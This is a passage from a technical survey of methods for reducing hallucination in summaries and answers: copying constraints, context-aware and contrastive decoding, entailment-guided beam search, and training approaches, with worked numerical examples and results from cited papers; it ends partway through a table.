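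The pointer therefore makes "Beijing" unlikely but still possible. It restricts the output to the source's words only if *g* is fixed at zero. PtGen, the copying model that Maynez and colleagues tested, could still use words from outside the source, and most of its summaries added information that the source didn't contain.

A ban on names and numbers that aren't in the source leaves the model free to choose its other words. The software lists the source's names and numbers and blocks any token that would start or continue a different one. The list also needs acceptable variants, because a faithful summary might use "Chinese" and "12" where the source has "China" and "a dozen". Choosing these variants is difficult because allowing too few blocks faithful wording, while allowing too many lets the model add names and numbers that the source doesn't support.

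### How exact words can mislead

The Biden sentence contains the phrases "Joe Biden is traveling to", "Ukraine", "next week to discuss" and "China". Joined in that order, they form the false claim "Joe Biden is traveling to Ukraine next week to discuss China."

*Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (Long, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses two measures of copying. Copy coverage is the share of an answer's tokens that lie in copied fragments. Copy density is the sum of the squares of the fragments' lengths, divided by the length of the answer. It gives more credit to long fragments, which leave fewer joins where a false connection can arise. Counting words instead of tokens, the original sentence and the false one both have a coverage of 1. But the original is a single 11-word fragment with a density of 11, while the false version has fragments of 5, 1, 4 and 1 words, so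 its density is (25 + 1 + 16 + 1) / 11 ≈ 3.9.

Even an unbroken quotation can mislead by omission. If the source is "The dam will hold unless the rain continues", the quotation "The dam will hold" is exact but leaves out the condition.

Out-of-context quotations can be rare when a capable model picks the quotations. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, had GPT-4 answer questions mostly in quotations, which averaged 14.5 words. Of the 1,383 citations they examined, only 3 failed to support the answer, all because the quotation was out of context. In one case, GPT-4 quoted a statement about the right to property in India from a quiz page where students had to judge whether the statement was correct.

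Selecting whole sentences prevents the swap in the Biden example but not every false connection. For *Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022), people checked 1,600 summaries that 16 systems had assembled from news articles, mostly by selecting whole sentences. At least one problem was found in 30.3% of the summaries. In one article, most climbers fail to reach the top of Mount Everest but leave trash behind, and "that's why" an Indian army team plans to collect it. A summary that left out the trash made the climbers' failure look like the reason for the expedition.

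The 30.3% figure covers more than unsupported claims. It also includes summaries that are merely unclear, such as those with a "he" that could refer to anyone, and summaries that give a biased impression. Only two of the five types of problem produce a claim that the source doesn't entail: a reference to the wrong thing (3.9% of summaries) and a false connection between statements (1.1%). At most 5% of the summaries therefore contained such a claim. The system that took the first three sentences of each article had the fewest problems, probably because neighboring sentences keep their context.

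A quotation can also be accurate but fail to answer the question. In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) describe a search tool for research papers that they call hallucination-free because it returns only exact passages. They tested several models on 100 pairs of a query and a passage, 53 of which had nothing relevant to extract. The best model, a small one trained for the task, had a word-level F1 of 53.6%. About 65% of the words it selected were relevant, and it found about 45% of the relevant words. It returned nothing for 60 passages. One version of Mistral Small returned nothing for only 35, so it must have quoted from at least 18 of the 53 passages with nothing relevant. An operator who uses quotations still needs to test whether the system returns nothing when the passage has nothing relevant.

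### Constrained beam search

Some constraints try to block unsupported wording without requiring exact copying. *Don't Say What You Don't Know* (King, Shen and colleagues, 2022) introduces PINOCCHIO, a method that does this during beam search, which extends several candidate texts at once and keeps the most probable. PINOCCHIO checks the likely next tokens before BART, an older summarization model, can use them.

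A token passes if any of eight checks succeeds. Some checks compare it with the source text the model is attending to. Others pass tokens the model is confident about, or very common words such as "the". If none of the likely tokens passes, the software removes the last token from each candidate and tries another path. If it has to back up too often, it produces no summary.

Human raters judged 42.2% of PINOCCHIO's summaries of BBC articles fully consistent with the source, compared with 28.7% of BART's. For descriptions of scientific concepts, the shares were 39.6% for PINOCCHIO and 20.9% for BART. PINOCCHIO's output was slightly less fluent than BART's on both tasks.

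PINOCCHIO also declined to write for about a quarter of the inputs, so the counts give a clearer picture than the percentages.

| Task | Method | Fully consistent | Not fully consistent | No output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC articles | BART | 81 | 201 | 0 |
| BBC articles | PINOCCHIO | 89 | 122 | 71 |
| Scientific concepts | BART | 56 | 212 | 0 |
| Scientific concepts | PINOCCHIO | 82 | 125 | 61 |

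On the BBC articles, PINOCCHIO produced far fewer faulty summaries but only eight more good ones. On the scientific concepts, it did better on both counts.

PINOCCHIO can block a token completely, but its checks are only rules of thumb. The confidence check is especially weak when the output must stay within the source. A model whose training data covered Trump's announcement may be very confident about "Mar-a-Lago", and the name would pass even though the transcript doesn't contain it. King and colleagues also found that settings chosen for BART didn't carry over directly to another summarizer.

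### Selecting first and writing second

Another way to allow natural prose is to choose exact passages first and have the model write only from those. In *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), the model selects spans from the source, groups them by planned sentence, and writes each sentence from its group. The spans in that group serve as the sentence's citations.

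One version uses small trained models, and during the first two steps software stops them from writing any sequence of words that isn't in the source. People evaluated the other version, which prompted Gemini to copy spans and used software to drop any that weren't in the source. Neither version constrains the wording of the final sentences.

The evaluation compared this method with a prompt that makes Gemini cite whole documents. Raters judged whether the citations fully supported each sentence.

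| Task | Method | Sentences fully supported | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | Select first | 94.4% | 35 seconds |
| Answering questions | Cite whole documents | 87.6% | 59 seconds |
| Summarizing several articles | Select first | 79.9% | 22 seconds |
| Summarizing several articles | Cite whole documents | 89.3% | 47 seconds |

Selecting source spans before writing made checking much faster on both tasks, but the summaries were less well supported. That drop doesn't necessarily mean more hallucination, because checking a sentence against a short span is stricter than checking it against a whole document. About 42% of the 109 unsupported sentences had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same source sentence as the span or in the next one. Gemini still had access to the text around the selected spans while writing, which probably explains how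 those details got in. Giving it only the spans might prevent this, but a span is easier to misread without its context.

*Where did you get that?* (Violet B, Conroy and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary summaries by GPT-3.5 Turbo with hybrid ones, using experiments from 2023. For a hybrid summary, a separate program extracted important sentences, and GPT-3.5 rewrote them with instructions to add nothing. Software then matched each summary sentence with passages that might support it, and annotators recorded whether any passage contradicted the sentence.

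On news articles, annotators reported contradictions in 5 of 90 judgments of hybrid summaries (5.6%) and 12 of 90 judgments of ordinary ones (13.3%), a difference of only 7 judgments. On social media posts and news snippets about disasters, both rates were 8.9%.

Most of these contradictions also weren't hallucinations. Often the software had matched a correct sentence with a passage about a different time. When the researchers reviewed the news cases, they found one invented detail in each kind of summary. The hybrid summary changed how long a woman had been married to a man, almost 10 years, into how long she had known him. Rewriting can therefore distort even a short extract, but the study is too small to show how much extraction helps.

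Long and colleagues compared three ways of prompting a model to copy from the source. The first arranges selected sentences without changing them, the second lets the model add short transitions between them, and the third revises a draft until it copies enough of the source. The table gives averages for DeepSeek-V3 over three question sets. Two detectors scored faithfulness, and a judge model rated hallucination by comparing answers.

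| Prompt | Faithfulness (higher is better) | Hallucination rating (higher is better) | Perplexity (lower is more fluent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with citations | 74.6 | 1,477 | 31.3 |
| Ordered sentences | 91.0 | 1,573 | 40.3 |
| Sentences with links | 80.5 | 1,390 | 32.8 |
| Revised draft | 88.9 | 1,583 | 26.1 |

Adding linking phrases lowered the hallucination rating for three of the four models tested. However, a phrase such as "as a result" can imply a cause that no source sentence states. The high faithfulness scores may partly reflect a bias in the detectors, since Violet B and colleagues found that SummaC, a similar detector, consistently scored extracted text higher. None of the three prompts guarantees exact copying, because a model may not follow its instructions.

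### Citations with verified quotations

Some commercial services attach exact quotations to an answer that the model writes freely. The Citations feature for Anthropic's Claude models first splits each document into sentences, as Anthropic explains in its announcement. Claude then cites sentences as it writes, and software extracts the cited text from the document. Anthropic guarantees in the feature's documentation, *Citations*, that every citation points to a real passage.

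The guarantee doesn't cover the claim beside the citation. Claude could write that Trump announced his run at Mar-a-Lago and cite the transcript's sentence about the announcement. The citation would be valid, but it wouldn't support the location. The citation is still useful because a reader can find the gap by checking the cited sentence instead of searching the whole document.

### The cost of quotation

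Worledge and colleagues had crowd workers rate seven systems, ranging from quotation to free writing, on 480 questions. Perceived usefulness was up to 200% higher for the freest system than for the most extractive one, but the share of properly cited sentences was up to 50% lower, and readers took up to three times as long to check a sentence. Just paraphrasing the quotations increased checking time by more than 40%.

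Raters judged usefulness by impression and didn't check whether the answers were correct. A sentence without a proper citation may still be supported somewhere in the source, so the citation results measure how easily readers can verify an answer, not its hallucination rate.

Quotation can leave a question unanswered when the sources don't state the conclusion. On questions that required combining facts from several sources, about half of the quoted answers rated below the top score for usefulness had this problem. The quotation-based system, when asked whether the directors of two films came from the same country, listed facts about the films and directors but never answered "no". A model that could shorten the quotations and draw conclusions from them gave the answer in one sentence. This model's answers seemed about as useful as those from Google's Gemini app and had proper citations more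 than five times as often.

Copying from a source can keep a summary faithful, but a company that publishes the summary may infringe the source's copyright. The GDELT Project told the model Bison to summarize a news article in its own words without copying any text, but found that the summary's wording still came almost entirely from the article.

Quotation suits tasks in which the source's wording is already usable and the reader mainly needs to find it. Worledge and colleagues suggest it for searches through legal documents, patient histories and research papers. Explaining a medical record to a patient or turning a conversation with a doctor into clinical notes requires new wording, so quotation doesn't suit those tasks. For them, Worledge and colleagues recommend paraphrases that stay close to cited quotations, with an expert checking the result.

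If the source is a single sentence, a system that selects whole sentences can only return that sentence or nothing, and neither requires a language model.

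## Shifting word probabilities toward the source

Decoding software can raise the scores of words that the source makes more likely, without forbidding any others. The model can then paraphrase freely, but nothing guarantees that it stays within the source. Many of these methods build on context-aware decoding, which runs the model twice for every token, once with the source in the prompt and once without it.

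### Context-aware decoding

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, compare a token's probability with the source to its probability without it. A ratio above 1 means that the source made the token more likely. They multiply the ordinary probability by this ratio, raised to a power *a*:

*p*(*w*) ∝ *p*<sub>with</sub>(*w*) × (*p*<sub>with</sub>(*w*) / *p*<sub>without</sub>(*w*))<sup>*a*</sup>

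The symbol ∝ means that the software then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. A token's logit differs from the logarithm of its probability only by an amount that is the same for every token, and the rescaling removes that amount. Each token's adjusted score is therefore

*s*(*w*) = (1 + *a*) × *z*<sub>with</sub>(*w*) − *a* × *z*<sub>without</sub>(*w*),

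where *z* is the logit. At *a* = 0 this is ordinary decoding, and a larger *a* gives more weight to the difference between the two runs.

Suppose a model summarizing GDELT's Biden item has written "Biden will travel to China next week to discuss" and is choosing between only two tokens. With *a* = 0.5, the scores are as follows.

| Token | Logit with source | Logit without source | Adjusted score | Probability before | Probability after |
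|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 3.0 | 0.5 | 4.25 | 45% | 72% |
| trade | 3.2 | 3.0 | 3.30 | 55% | 28% |

"Trade" led at first because it suits almost any presidential trip to China. It scores nearly as well without the source, so the subtraction removes most of its advantage. In this example, any *a* above about 0.09 puts "Ukraine" ahead, and *a* = 1 raises its probability to 89%.

The formula can also promote a poor continuation. A third token might have a logit of 1.0 with the source and −6.0 without it. Its ordinary probability is only 6%, but its adjusted score of 4.5 makes it the most likely of the three, at 48%. Contrast can damage fluency in this way, so some later methods adjust only tokens that already rank highly.

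### The original experiments

Shi and colleagues tested eight models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters from the OPT, GPT-Neo, LLaMA and FLAN-T5 families. They used *a* = 0.5 for news summaries and *a* = 1 for tests in which the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training. One such test, NQ-Swap, uses the passages with swapped names from the 2021 study by Longpre and colleagues. In another, MemoTrap, the model must end a proverb with an unusual word, such as "Better late than early".

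The table compares the largest LLaMA with the largest FLAN-T5, a model trained to follow instructions. FactKB is an automatic score for factual consistency, and the other rows show the percentage of exactly correct answers.

| Test | LLaMA-30B, ordinary | LLaMA-30B, context-aware | FLAN-T5-11B, ordinary | FLAN-T5-11B, context-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC summaries (FactKB) | 47.7 | 66.4 | 29.8 | 35.0 |
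| MemoTrap | 25.8 | 50.6 | 82.0 | 88.7 |
| NQ-Swap | 9.6 | 37.7 | 73.0 | 77.1 |
| Same questions, original passages | 23.8 | 34.0 | 85.5 | 82.5 |

LLaMA's score on NQ-Swap nearly quadrupled, but the model still missed the answer in the passage more than 60% of the time. FLAN-T5 gained only four points on NQ-Swap and lost three on the original passages. Shi and colleagues attribute that loss to FLAN-T5 having been trained on those questions. Most models now in use are instruction-tuned, like FLAN-T5, so its results are probably the better guide to what an operator can expect.

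Part of the gain on summaries may come from making sampling less random. If two tokens are equally likely without the source, the formula multiplies the gap between their scores by 1 + *a*. With *a* = 0.5, this has the same effect as lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.67. Shi and colleagues sampled their summaries at random, so less randomness alone could have made them more faithful. They always took the top token in the conflict tests, so reduced randomness can't explain the gains there.

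### Adapting the strength of the contrast

A fixed *a* can make answers worse when the source and the model's memory agree, because the right answer then scores well in both runs and the subtraction penalizes it. *Accept or Repair* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model is asked how many games in a row the University of Connecticut's women's basketball team has won. The passage mentions the team's "two longest winning streaks" and then gives the longest as 111 games. The model answered 111 with ordinary decoding and "two" with context-aware decoding.

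Several successors vary the strength from token to token. According to *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), AdaCAD sets it from the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two runs, while CoCoA uses the model's confidence in each token. Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. For "Ukraine" and "trade" it is about 0.14. With the strength *a* set to that value, "Ukraine" rises to only 53%.

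Lee and colleagues compared these methods on six models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and combine accuracy on multiple-choice questions and word overlap with the correct answer.

| Method | Passages that contradict common knowledge | Ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Instruction to answer only from the passage | 62.5 | 74.6 |
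| Context-aware decoding | 68.1 | 72.6 |
| AdaCAD | 63.4 | 74.8 |
| Context-aware decoding with the instruction | 69.9 | 71.1 |
| Accept-or-Repair | 72.8 | 77.0 |

Context-aware decoding corrected 22% of the wrong answers on contrary passages but made 12% of the right answers on ordinary passages wrong. AdaCAD avoided the loss on ordinary passages but kept less than half of the gain on contrary ones.

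Lee and colleagues propose Accept-or-Repair, which uses contrastive decoding only when an answer seems to need it. The model first answers normally, and the software accepts the answer if it occurs in the passage. Otherwise, the model also answers without the passage, to show what it remembers. It then tries up to two replacements, one with context-aware decoding and one that contrasts the prompt with an instruction to ignore the passage. The software returns the first replacement that occurs in the passage, but rejects any that repeats the remembered answer when the passage favors a different answer.

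This procedure turned only 4 of 24,639 correct answers on ordinary passages into errors. But it depends on matching words, so it works for short answers and single sentences but not for a summary that paraphrases. If no replacement passes, it still returns an unsupported answer. A system restricted to its source would need to return "not stated" instead.

Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, found that contrast is seldom necessary. At each token, their method uses the probabilities computed without the source, those computed with it, or a contrast of the two when neither seems reliable. It used contrast for only 1% to 2% of tokens. In a small test on Llama-3.1-8B, removing contrast changed accuracy by at most one point.

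Unlike a system that must stay within its source, their method is meant to keep correct answers from memory. In one example, the passage mentions a major announcement about US relations with China in 1978, and the question is when the two countries normalized relations. The method kept the remembered answer, January 1, 1979. The date is correct, but the passage doesn't contain it, so it is an extrinsic hallucination.

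### Boosting words that occur in the source

Context-aware decoding boosts any token that the source makes more likely, including tokens that don't appear in the source. Two later methods boost only tokens that appear in the source.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced DAGCD in *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations*. They found that when a model answered wrongly from a passage, the first token of the right answer ranked second to fourth by probability in 43% of cases and in the top ten in 66%. A modest increase in that token's probability could therefore correct many errors.

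To choose which tokens to boost, DAGCD looks at how much attention each source token receives from ten attention heads. A small classifier, trained on 100 examples, picks out the tokens the model seems to be using. The new probability is

*P*′(*w*) = *P*(*w*) + *α* × *H* × *U*(*w*),

where *U* divides a total weight of 1 among the chosen source tokens and *H* is the normalized entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty. The constant *α* is 2 for models fresh from the first stage of training and 4 for instruction-trained ones. DAGCD boosts only tokens already in the model's top ten. If *H* is 0.1 and "Ukraine" receives all the weight, an instruction-trained model's score for it rises from 0.45 to 0.85, ahead of "trade" at 0.55. The model runs only once per token.

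The table gives the average percentage of exactly correct answers over seven question collections.

| Model | Ordinary decoding | Context-aware decoding | DAGCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 43.1% | 42.6% | 49.3% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 57.8% | 57.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 49.7% | 49.0% | 55.0% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 59.9% | 59.4% | 61.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.6% | 39.0% | 59.5% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 57.0% | 50.7% | 59.0% |

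DAGCD added 5 to 13 points for the models without instruction training but only 0.6 to 2 points for the others. Context-aware decoding did worse than ordinary decoding on all six models. Every passage in the test contained the correct answer, which favors a method that promotes the passage's words. The test didn't measure what DAGCD does when the answer is missing.

*Context-Fidelity Boosting* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule that adds a bonus to the logit of every token that appears in the source. With a bonus of 1, the logit of "Ukraine" would rise from 3.0 to 4.0 and its probability from 45% to 69%. In a second version, the bonus grows with the divergence between the model's predictions with and without the source. A third version gives more of the bonus to source tokens that receive more attention or are closer in meaning to the source as a whole.

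On BBC summaries by Llama 3 8B, the second version had a FactKB score of 66.9, compared with 45.8 for context-aware decoding and 42.8 for AdaCAD. The order reversed on NQ-Swap, where AdaCAD answered 86.5% of the questions correctly, context-aware decoding 58.5%, and the boosting methods no more than 35%. A bonus helps the model use the source's words but doesn't lower the score of a remembered answer, which may be too high to overtake. The main comparisons leave out ordinary decoding, so they don't show how much boosting improves on it.

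Three annotators rated outputs generated from CNN and Daily Mail articles and NQ-Swap on a scale of 1 to 5. The third version scored 4.31 for faithfulness, against 4.03 for AdaCAD and 3.82 for context-aware decoding, and all three methods scored about 4.2 for fluency. However, very large bonuses made news summaries worse. A fixed bonus also encourages repetition, because a word such as "Ukraine" keeps its bonus after it has appeared in the sentence.

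Comparisons between these papers are unreliable because each one runs the competing methods itself. COIECD, another relative of context-aware decoding, treats tokens differently when the source conflicts with the model's memory. On NQ-Swap with Llama 2 13B Chat, Huang and colleagues report 62.5% correct answers for COIECD, while Zhang and colleagues report 1.5%. For context-aware decoding, they report 60.8% and 44.9%, respectively. Differences in prompts, sampling and scoring may explain some of these gaps.

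### Steering a large model with a small one

In *SFAD* (speculative factuality-aware decoding), Chen, Wang and Hu (2026) combine this kind of adjustment with speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them together. This takes less time than having the large model generate them one by one. Ordinary speculative decoding is meant to leave the large model's output unchanged, but in SFAD the draft model can also correct that output.

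Chen and colleagues trained the draft model, Qwen3-1.7B, to prefer faithful responses to altered ones. SFAD intervenes when the draft model is confident and its probabilities differ sharply from the large model's. Where the large model's logits are lower, SFAD raises them toward the draft model's, and it leaves the others unchanged. For example, if the large model gives "Ukraine" a logit of 3.0 and "trade" 3.2, and the draft model gives them 4.5 and 1.0, a full correction raises "Ukraine" to 4.5 and leaves "trade" at 3.2. SFAD also excludes tokens that are implausible under the draft model.

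The table shows results with Qwen3-14B as the large model. Automatic detectors scored the first three tests, and the TriviaQA score is the percentage of exactly correct answers.

| Test | Ordinary decoding | Context-aware decoding | AdaCAD | SFAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC summaries | 72.9 | 84.3 | 85.8 | 87.4 |
| Dialogue summaries (TofuEval) | 59.8 | 83.2 | 85.1 | 87.5 |
| Long answers (CLAPNQ) | 59.7 | 60.2 | 62.4 | 90.9 |
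| Short answers (TriviaQA) | 53.9 | 41.4 | 82.1 | 85.1 |
| Time relative to ordinary decoding | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.15 to 2.20 | 0.78 to 0.85 |

For summaries, SFAD was only slightly more faithful than the other methods but more than twice as fast. Its advantage was far larger on long answers. Some of that advantage may come from overlap between training and test data, because a third of the draft model's training examples came from LLM-AggreFact, which draws on some of the same collections as the tests. The paper's headline speedup of 2.48 times comes from a test on 200 examples, while the times in the main comparisons correspond to only 1.2 to 1.3 times.

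### Beam search that checks entailment

The methods so far estimate which words the source makes more likely, but they don't check whether the source supports the resulting statement. An entailment model can check support directly, though it works poorly on unfinished sentences. *Improved Beam Search for Hallucination Mitigation in Abstractive Summarization* (Sridhar and Visser, 2022) solves this by completing each candidate before checking it.

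At each step of a beam search, their software has the summarization model complete every partial summary. An entailment model then scores the completed text against the article, and the software combines this score with the probability of the next token:

combined score = *α* × *P*<sub>entail</sub> + (1 − *α*) × *P*<sub>model</sub>.

Suppose the completion with "Ukraine" has an entailment score of 0.97 and the one with "trade" has a score of 0.03. With *α* = 0.8 and the earlier probabilities of 45% and 55%, their combined scores are 0.87 and 0.13. The search adds these scores over the whole text and keeps the best candidates.

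In one example, an article reports that the tennis player Venus Williams was involved in a car crash that led to a man's death. All five candidates from ordinary beam search stated that Williams had died. With entailment scoring, the candidates stated that police considered Williams at fault or were investigating.

The average improvement was much smaller. Four people rated summaries of 50 articles for faithfulness from 1 to 5. Entailment scoring averaged 3.48 and ordinary beam search 3.37, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Automatic scores mostly improved on BBC articles but fell on CNN and Daily Mail articles. Some errors also remained. For a football match that Malaga won with a late goal by its striker Charles, one version generated the claim that Atletico Madrid "lost 1-0 to Charles at the Nou Camp", which is Barcelona's stadium.

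*Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) begins by comparing standard ways of choosing tokens. Beam search generally gave the most faithful summaries and random sampling the least faithful. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, beam search had an automatic error score of 3.3, compared with 8.2 when the model always took the top token and 21.6 for sampling. Switching from sampling to beam search is therefore an easy improvement to try before more elaborate methods.

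Wan and colleagues then added two checks. The first ranks finished candidates by a combination of four automatic faithfulness scores. The second looks ahead during writing, much as Sridhar and Visser do, but measures similarity to the article instead of entailment. Both improved faithfulness in automatic and human evaluations. Wan and colleagues combined several scores because optimizing for one often made the others worse. In a 2019 experiment they cite, ranking finished summaries with an entailment model increased the number of unfaithful ones by 3%.

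Looking ahead is slow because the model has to write a complete summary for each option it considers. To save time, Wan and colleagues trained another copy of the model on the improved summaries. That copy wrote about equally faithful summaries in as little as one-sixth of the time. Both studies used BART, whose large version has 406 million parameters.

### When the source is silent

If the source has no effect on the next token, the two runs of context-aware decoding give the same logits, *z*. The formula then returns (1 + *a*)*z* − *az* = *z*, so the output doesn't change however large *a* is.

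A one-line source more often suggests details without stating them. Suppose the model has gone on to write "Biden will meet". The Biden sentence mentions China, which makes "Xi" more likely than it would be without the source. If "Xi" has logits of 4.0 with the source and 1.5 without, and "lawmakers" has 2.5 in both cases, then *a* = 0.5 raises the probability of "Xi" from 82% to 94%. The source supports neither continuation, so the method has only shifted probability toward the more plausible of two invented details. A bonus for source tokens wouldn't make "Xi" more likely, but it wouldn't stop the model from writing the name either.

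The output improves only if stopping or abstaining also gains probability. Suppose the model has just written "to discuss Ukraine" and can either stop or continue with "and". The logit for stopping is 2.0 with the source and 1.0 without it, while the logit for "and" is 3.0 with the source and 3.2 without it. Setting *a* to 0.5 raises the probability of stopping from 27% to 40%. But when the prompt contains no source, a model may reply that it has nothing to summarize, and subtracting that run's logits would make such a reply less likely.

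*When to Speak, When to Abstain* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) measured abstention on questions that models could answer from a passage, from memory, from both or from neither. Correct abstentions were scored with F1 on a scale of 0 to 100. For Llama 3 8B on one collection of questions, context-aware decoding scored 2.1, an ordinary prompt scored 2.2, and a prompt that told the model to abstain when necessary scored 52.1.

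Their own method, contrastive decoding with abstention, uses three runs: one with the passage, one without it, and one with an instruction to abstain. Each token's score is

*s*(*w*) = *w<sub>p</sub>z*<sub>memory</sub> + *w<sub>c</sub>z*<sub>source</sub> + (1 − *w<sub>p</sub>* − *w<sub>c</sub>*)*z*<sub>abstain</sub>.

The software estimates the weights from the model's uncertainty, so the abstaining run counts for more when neither memory nor the passage seems to help. This method scored 55.5 for abstention, only slightly better than the instruction alone. It beat the instruction by much more on answerable questions, with an F1 of 72.1 against 60.2, but some of those questions could be answered only from the model's memory. A system restricted to its source could set *w<sub>p</sub>* to zero, although Kim and colleagues designed the method to use memory and didn't test it this way.

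### Errors in the source

*From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) criticizes context-aware decoding and similar methods for assuming that the source is trustworthy. If speech recognition turns "China" into "Chile" in a transcript, these methods make "Chile" more likely, even where the model's knowledge of the news would have corrected the mistake. The summary is then faithful to the source but false, so someone has to check the source separately.

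### Cost and access

Context-aware decoding runs the model twice for every token, which *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) counts as twice the computation of ordinary decoding. Lee and colleagues measured an increase of only 18% because they counted tokens, including prompt tokens, and the prompt without the passage is short. With a one-line source, the two prompts are almost the same length, so the computation nearly doubles by either measure. Methods that run the model only once per token can also be slow. The most elaborate version of Context-Fidelity Boosting took 10.4 seconds per news summary, compared with 1.4 seconds for the fixed bonus.

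Contrastive methods need logits, which many commercial services don't provide. Tao and Agrawal couldn't run any of these methods on GPT-5-mini or GPT-5.2 for this reason. Operators of these models can still generate several complete answers and pick one that a detector accepts. Accept-or-Repair also works in a reduced form for short answers. When Lee and colleagues replaced its contrastive steps with new samples from the source-only prompt, its average score fell by 3 points but stayed above that of every contrastive method they tested.

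The gains may also be smaller on stronger models. These experiments used models with at most 70 billion parameters, and most used models with 14 billion or fewer. The newest model was from December 2025. In the comparison by Lee and colleagues, context-aware decoding left the average score of Llama-3.1-70B unchanged at 68.9, while instructing the model to answer only from the passage raised it to 73.4.

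## Training models to stay within the source

Training changes the model's parameters. Most of the work is done once, before the model is used, and the trained model then writes at its normal speed, whereas decoding methods leave the model unchanged and often add work to every answer. Researchers have tried cleaning or labeling the training examples, training on pairs of answers that the source does and doesn't support, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for supported text. All three require access to the model's parameters or to a service that trains the model for the operator.

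### Cleaning and labeling training examples

Models learn to add details from training examples that contain additions, but deleting those examples may leave too few to learn from. In *Controlled Hallucinations*, Filippova (2020) instead kept every example and labeled it. The data came from WikiBio, which pairs tables of facts about people with sentences from their Wikipedia biographies. An earlier study had found information that was not in the tables in 62% of the sentences.

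Fillippova scored each sentence in two ways. The simpler score is the share of its words that don't occur in the table:

score = 1 − (number of the sentence's words that are also in the table) / (number of words in the sentence).

The other score compares a model given the table with one that isn't, much as context-aware decoding does. It counts a word as unexplained if the model with the table predicted a different word and gave the actual word a lower probability than the model without the table did. Suppose a table lists a woman's profession but not her nationality, and the sentence calls her "a French writer". After "a", the model with the table predicts "writer", while the model without it gives more probability to nationalities such as "French", so "French" counts as unexplained.

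Filippova sorted the examples into five groups by score and started each input with a control code, a tag that identified the example's group. When the trained model wrote new sentences, the input always had the tag for the cleanest group. People then rated 200 outputs from each version.

| Training | Faithful | Faithful or mostly faithful | Table entries covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tags | 51% | 67% | 4.5 |
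| Tags based on word overlap | 76% | 82% | 4.3 |
| Tags based on the two models | 66% | 80% | 4.5 |

The tags made the output much more faithful with little or no loss of content. Deleting examples worked less well. When Filippova trained only on the cleanest 20% of the examples, an automatic measure of precision rose only from 75.9 to 76.3, while recall fell from 42.0 to 37.7.

These ratings are more lenient than the standard for a source-restricted system, because raters accepted statements that followed from ordinary background knowledge. The two-model score can be lenient too. A sentence calling a man a "yugoslav footballer and manager" got a perfect score, although his table had no occupation field and didn't mention "Yugoslav". The clubs and coaching dates in the table imply the occupation, but the nationality is harder to justify.

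*Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) tested both deletion and tags on the BBC articles that Maynez and colleagues had audited, using an entailment model to identify reference sentences that the articles didn't support. The same model classified 63.9% of generated summaries as supported with neither method, 74.5% with deletion and 71.6% with tags. But human raters found 31.3% of summaries supported with deletion and 27.3% without it, a difference within the margin of error.

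The filter was probably too weak. It kept 60% of the examples, although human raters judged only 23.6% of a sample of the journalists' own sentences to be supported by the source. If the sample is typical, about three in five of the examples it kept still contained additions.

### Training on pairs of answers

Fine-tuning on good answers doesn't show a model what to avoid. Preference training does, by teaching the model to favor one of two answers to the same prompt. *Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applies a common version of this method, direct preference optimization (DPO), to cases where the source conflicts with the model's memory.

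To build the pairs, the researchers had GPT-4 write passages containing true facts and then replaced some of the names. In one altered passage, the English footballer Bobby Moore is an American and Željko Komšić is the leader of the United States. The question is who is head of state of Moore's country. The preferred answer is Komšić, and the rejected one is Charles III, which is what a model would answer from memory. Both answers include the reasoning that leads to them.

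Let *x* be the passage and question, *y*<sub>+</sub> the preferred answer and *y*<sub>−</sub> the rejected one. If *π* is the probability under the model in training and *π*<sub>0</sub> the probability under the original model, the training minimizes the average of

loss = −log *σ*(*β* log [*π*(*y*<sub>+</sub>|*x*) / *π*<sub>0</sub>(*y*<sub>+</sub>|*x*)] − *β* log [*π*(*y*<sub>−</sub>|*x*) / *π*<sub>0</sub>(*y*<sub>−</sub>|*x*)]).

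The function *σ* turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the constant *β* controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behavior. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the original model.

Both ratios start at 1, so the loss starts at −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69. Suppose *β* is 0.5, and training doubles the probability of "Komšić" and cuts that of "Charles III" to an eighth of its starting value. The expression inside *σ* is then 0.5 × log 16 ≈ 1.39, and the loss falls to 0.22. The loss would be the same if the probability of "Komšić" halved and that of "Charles III" fell to a thirty-second of its starting value. The loss depends only on how the two probabilities change relative to each other, so reducing it doesn't guarantee that the faithful answer becomes more probable.

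The next table shows how often four models gave the passage's answer to questions with one altered fact. The prompt in the third column combined an instruction with a question about the opinion expressed in the passage.

| Model | Original | With a special prompt | Fine-tuned on faithful answers only | Context-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 61.5% | 77.3% | 63.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 35.8% | 32.7% | 36.9% | 69.7% |
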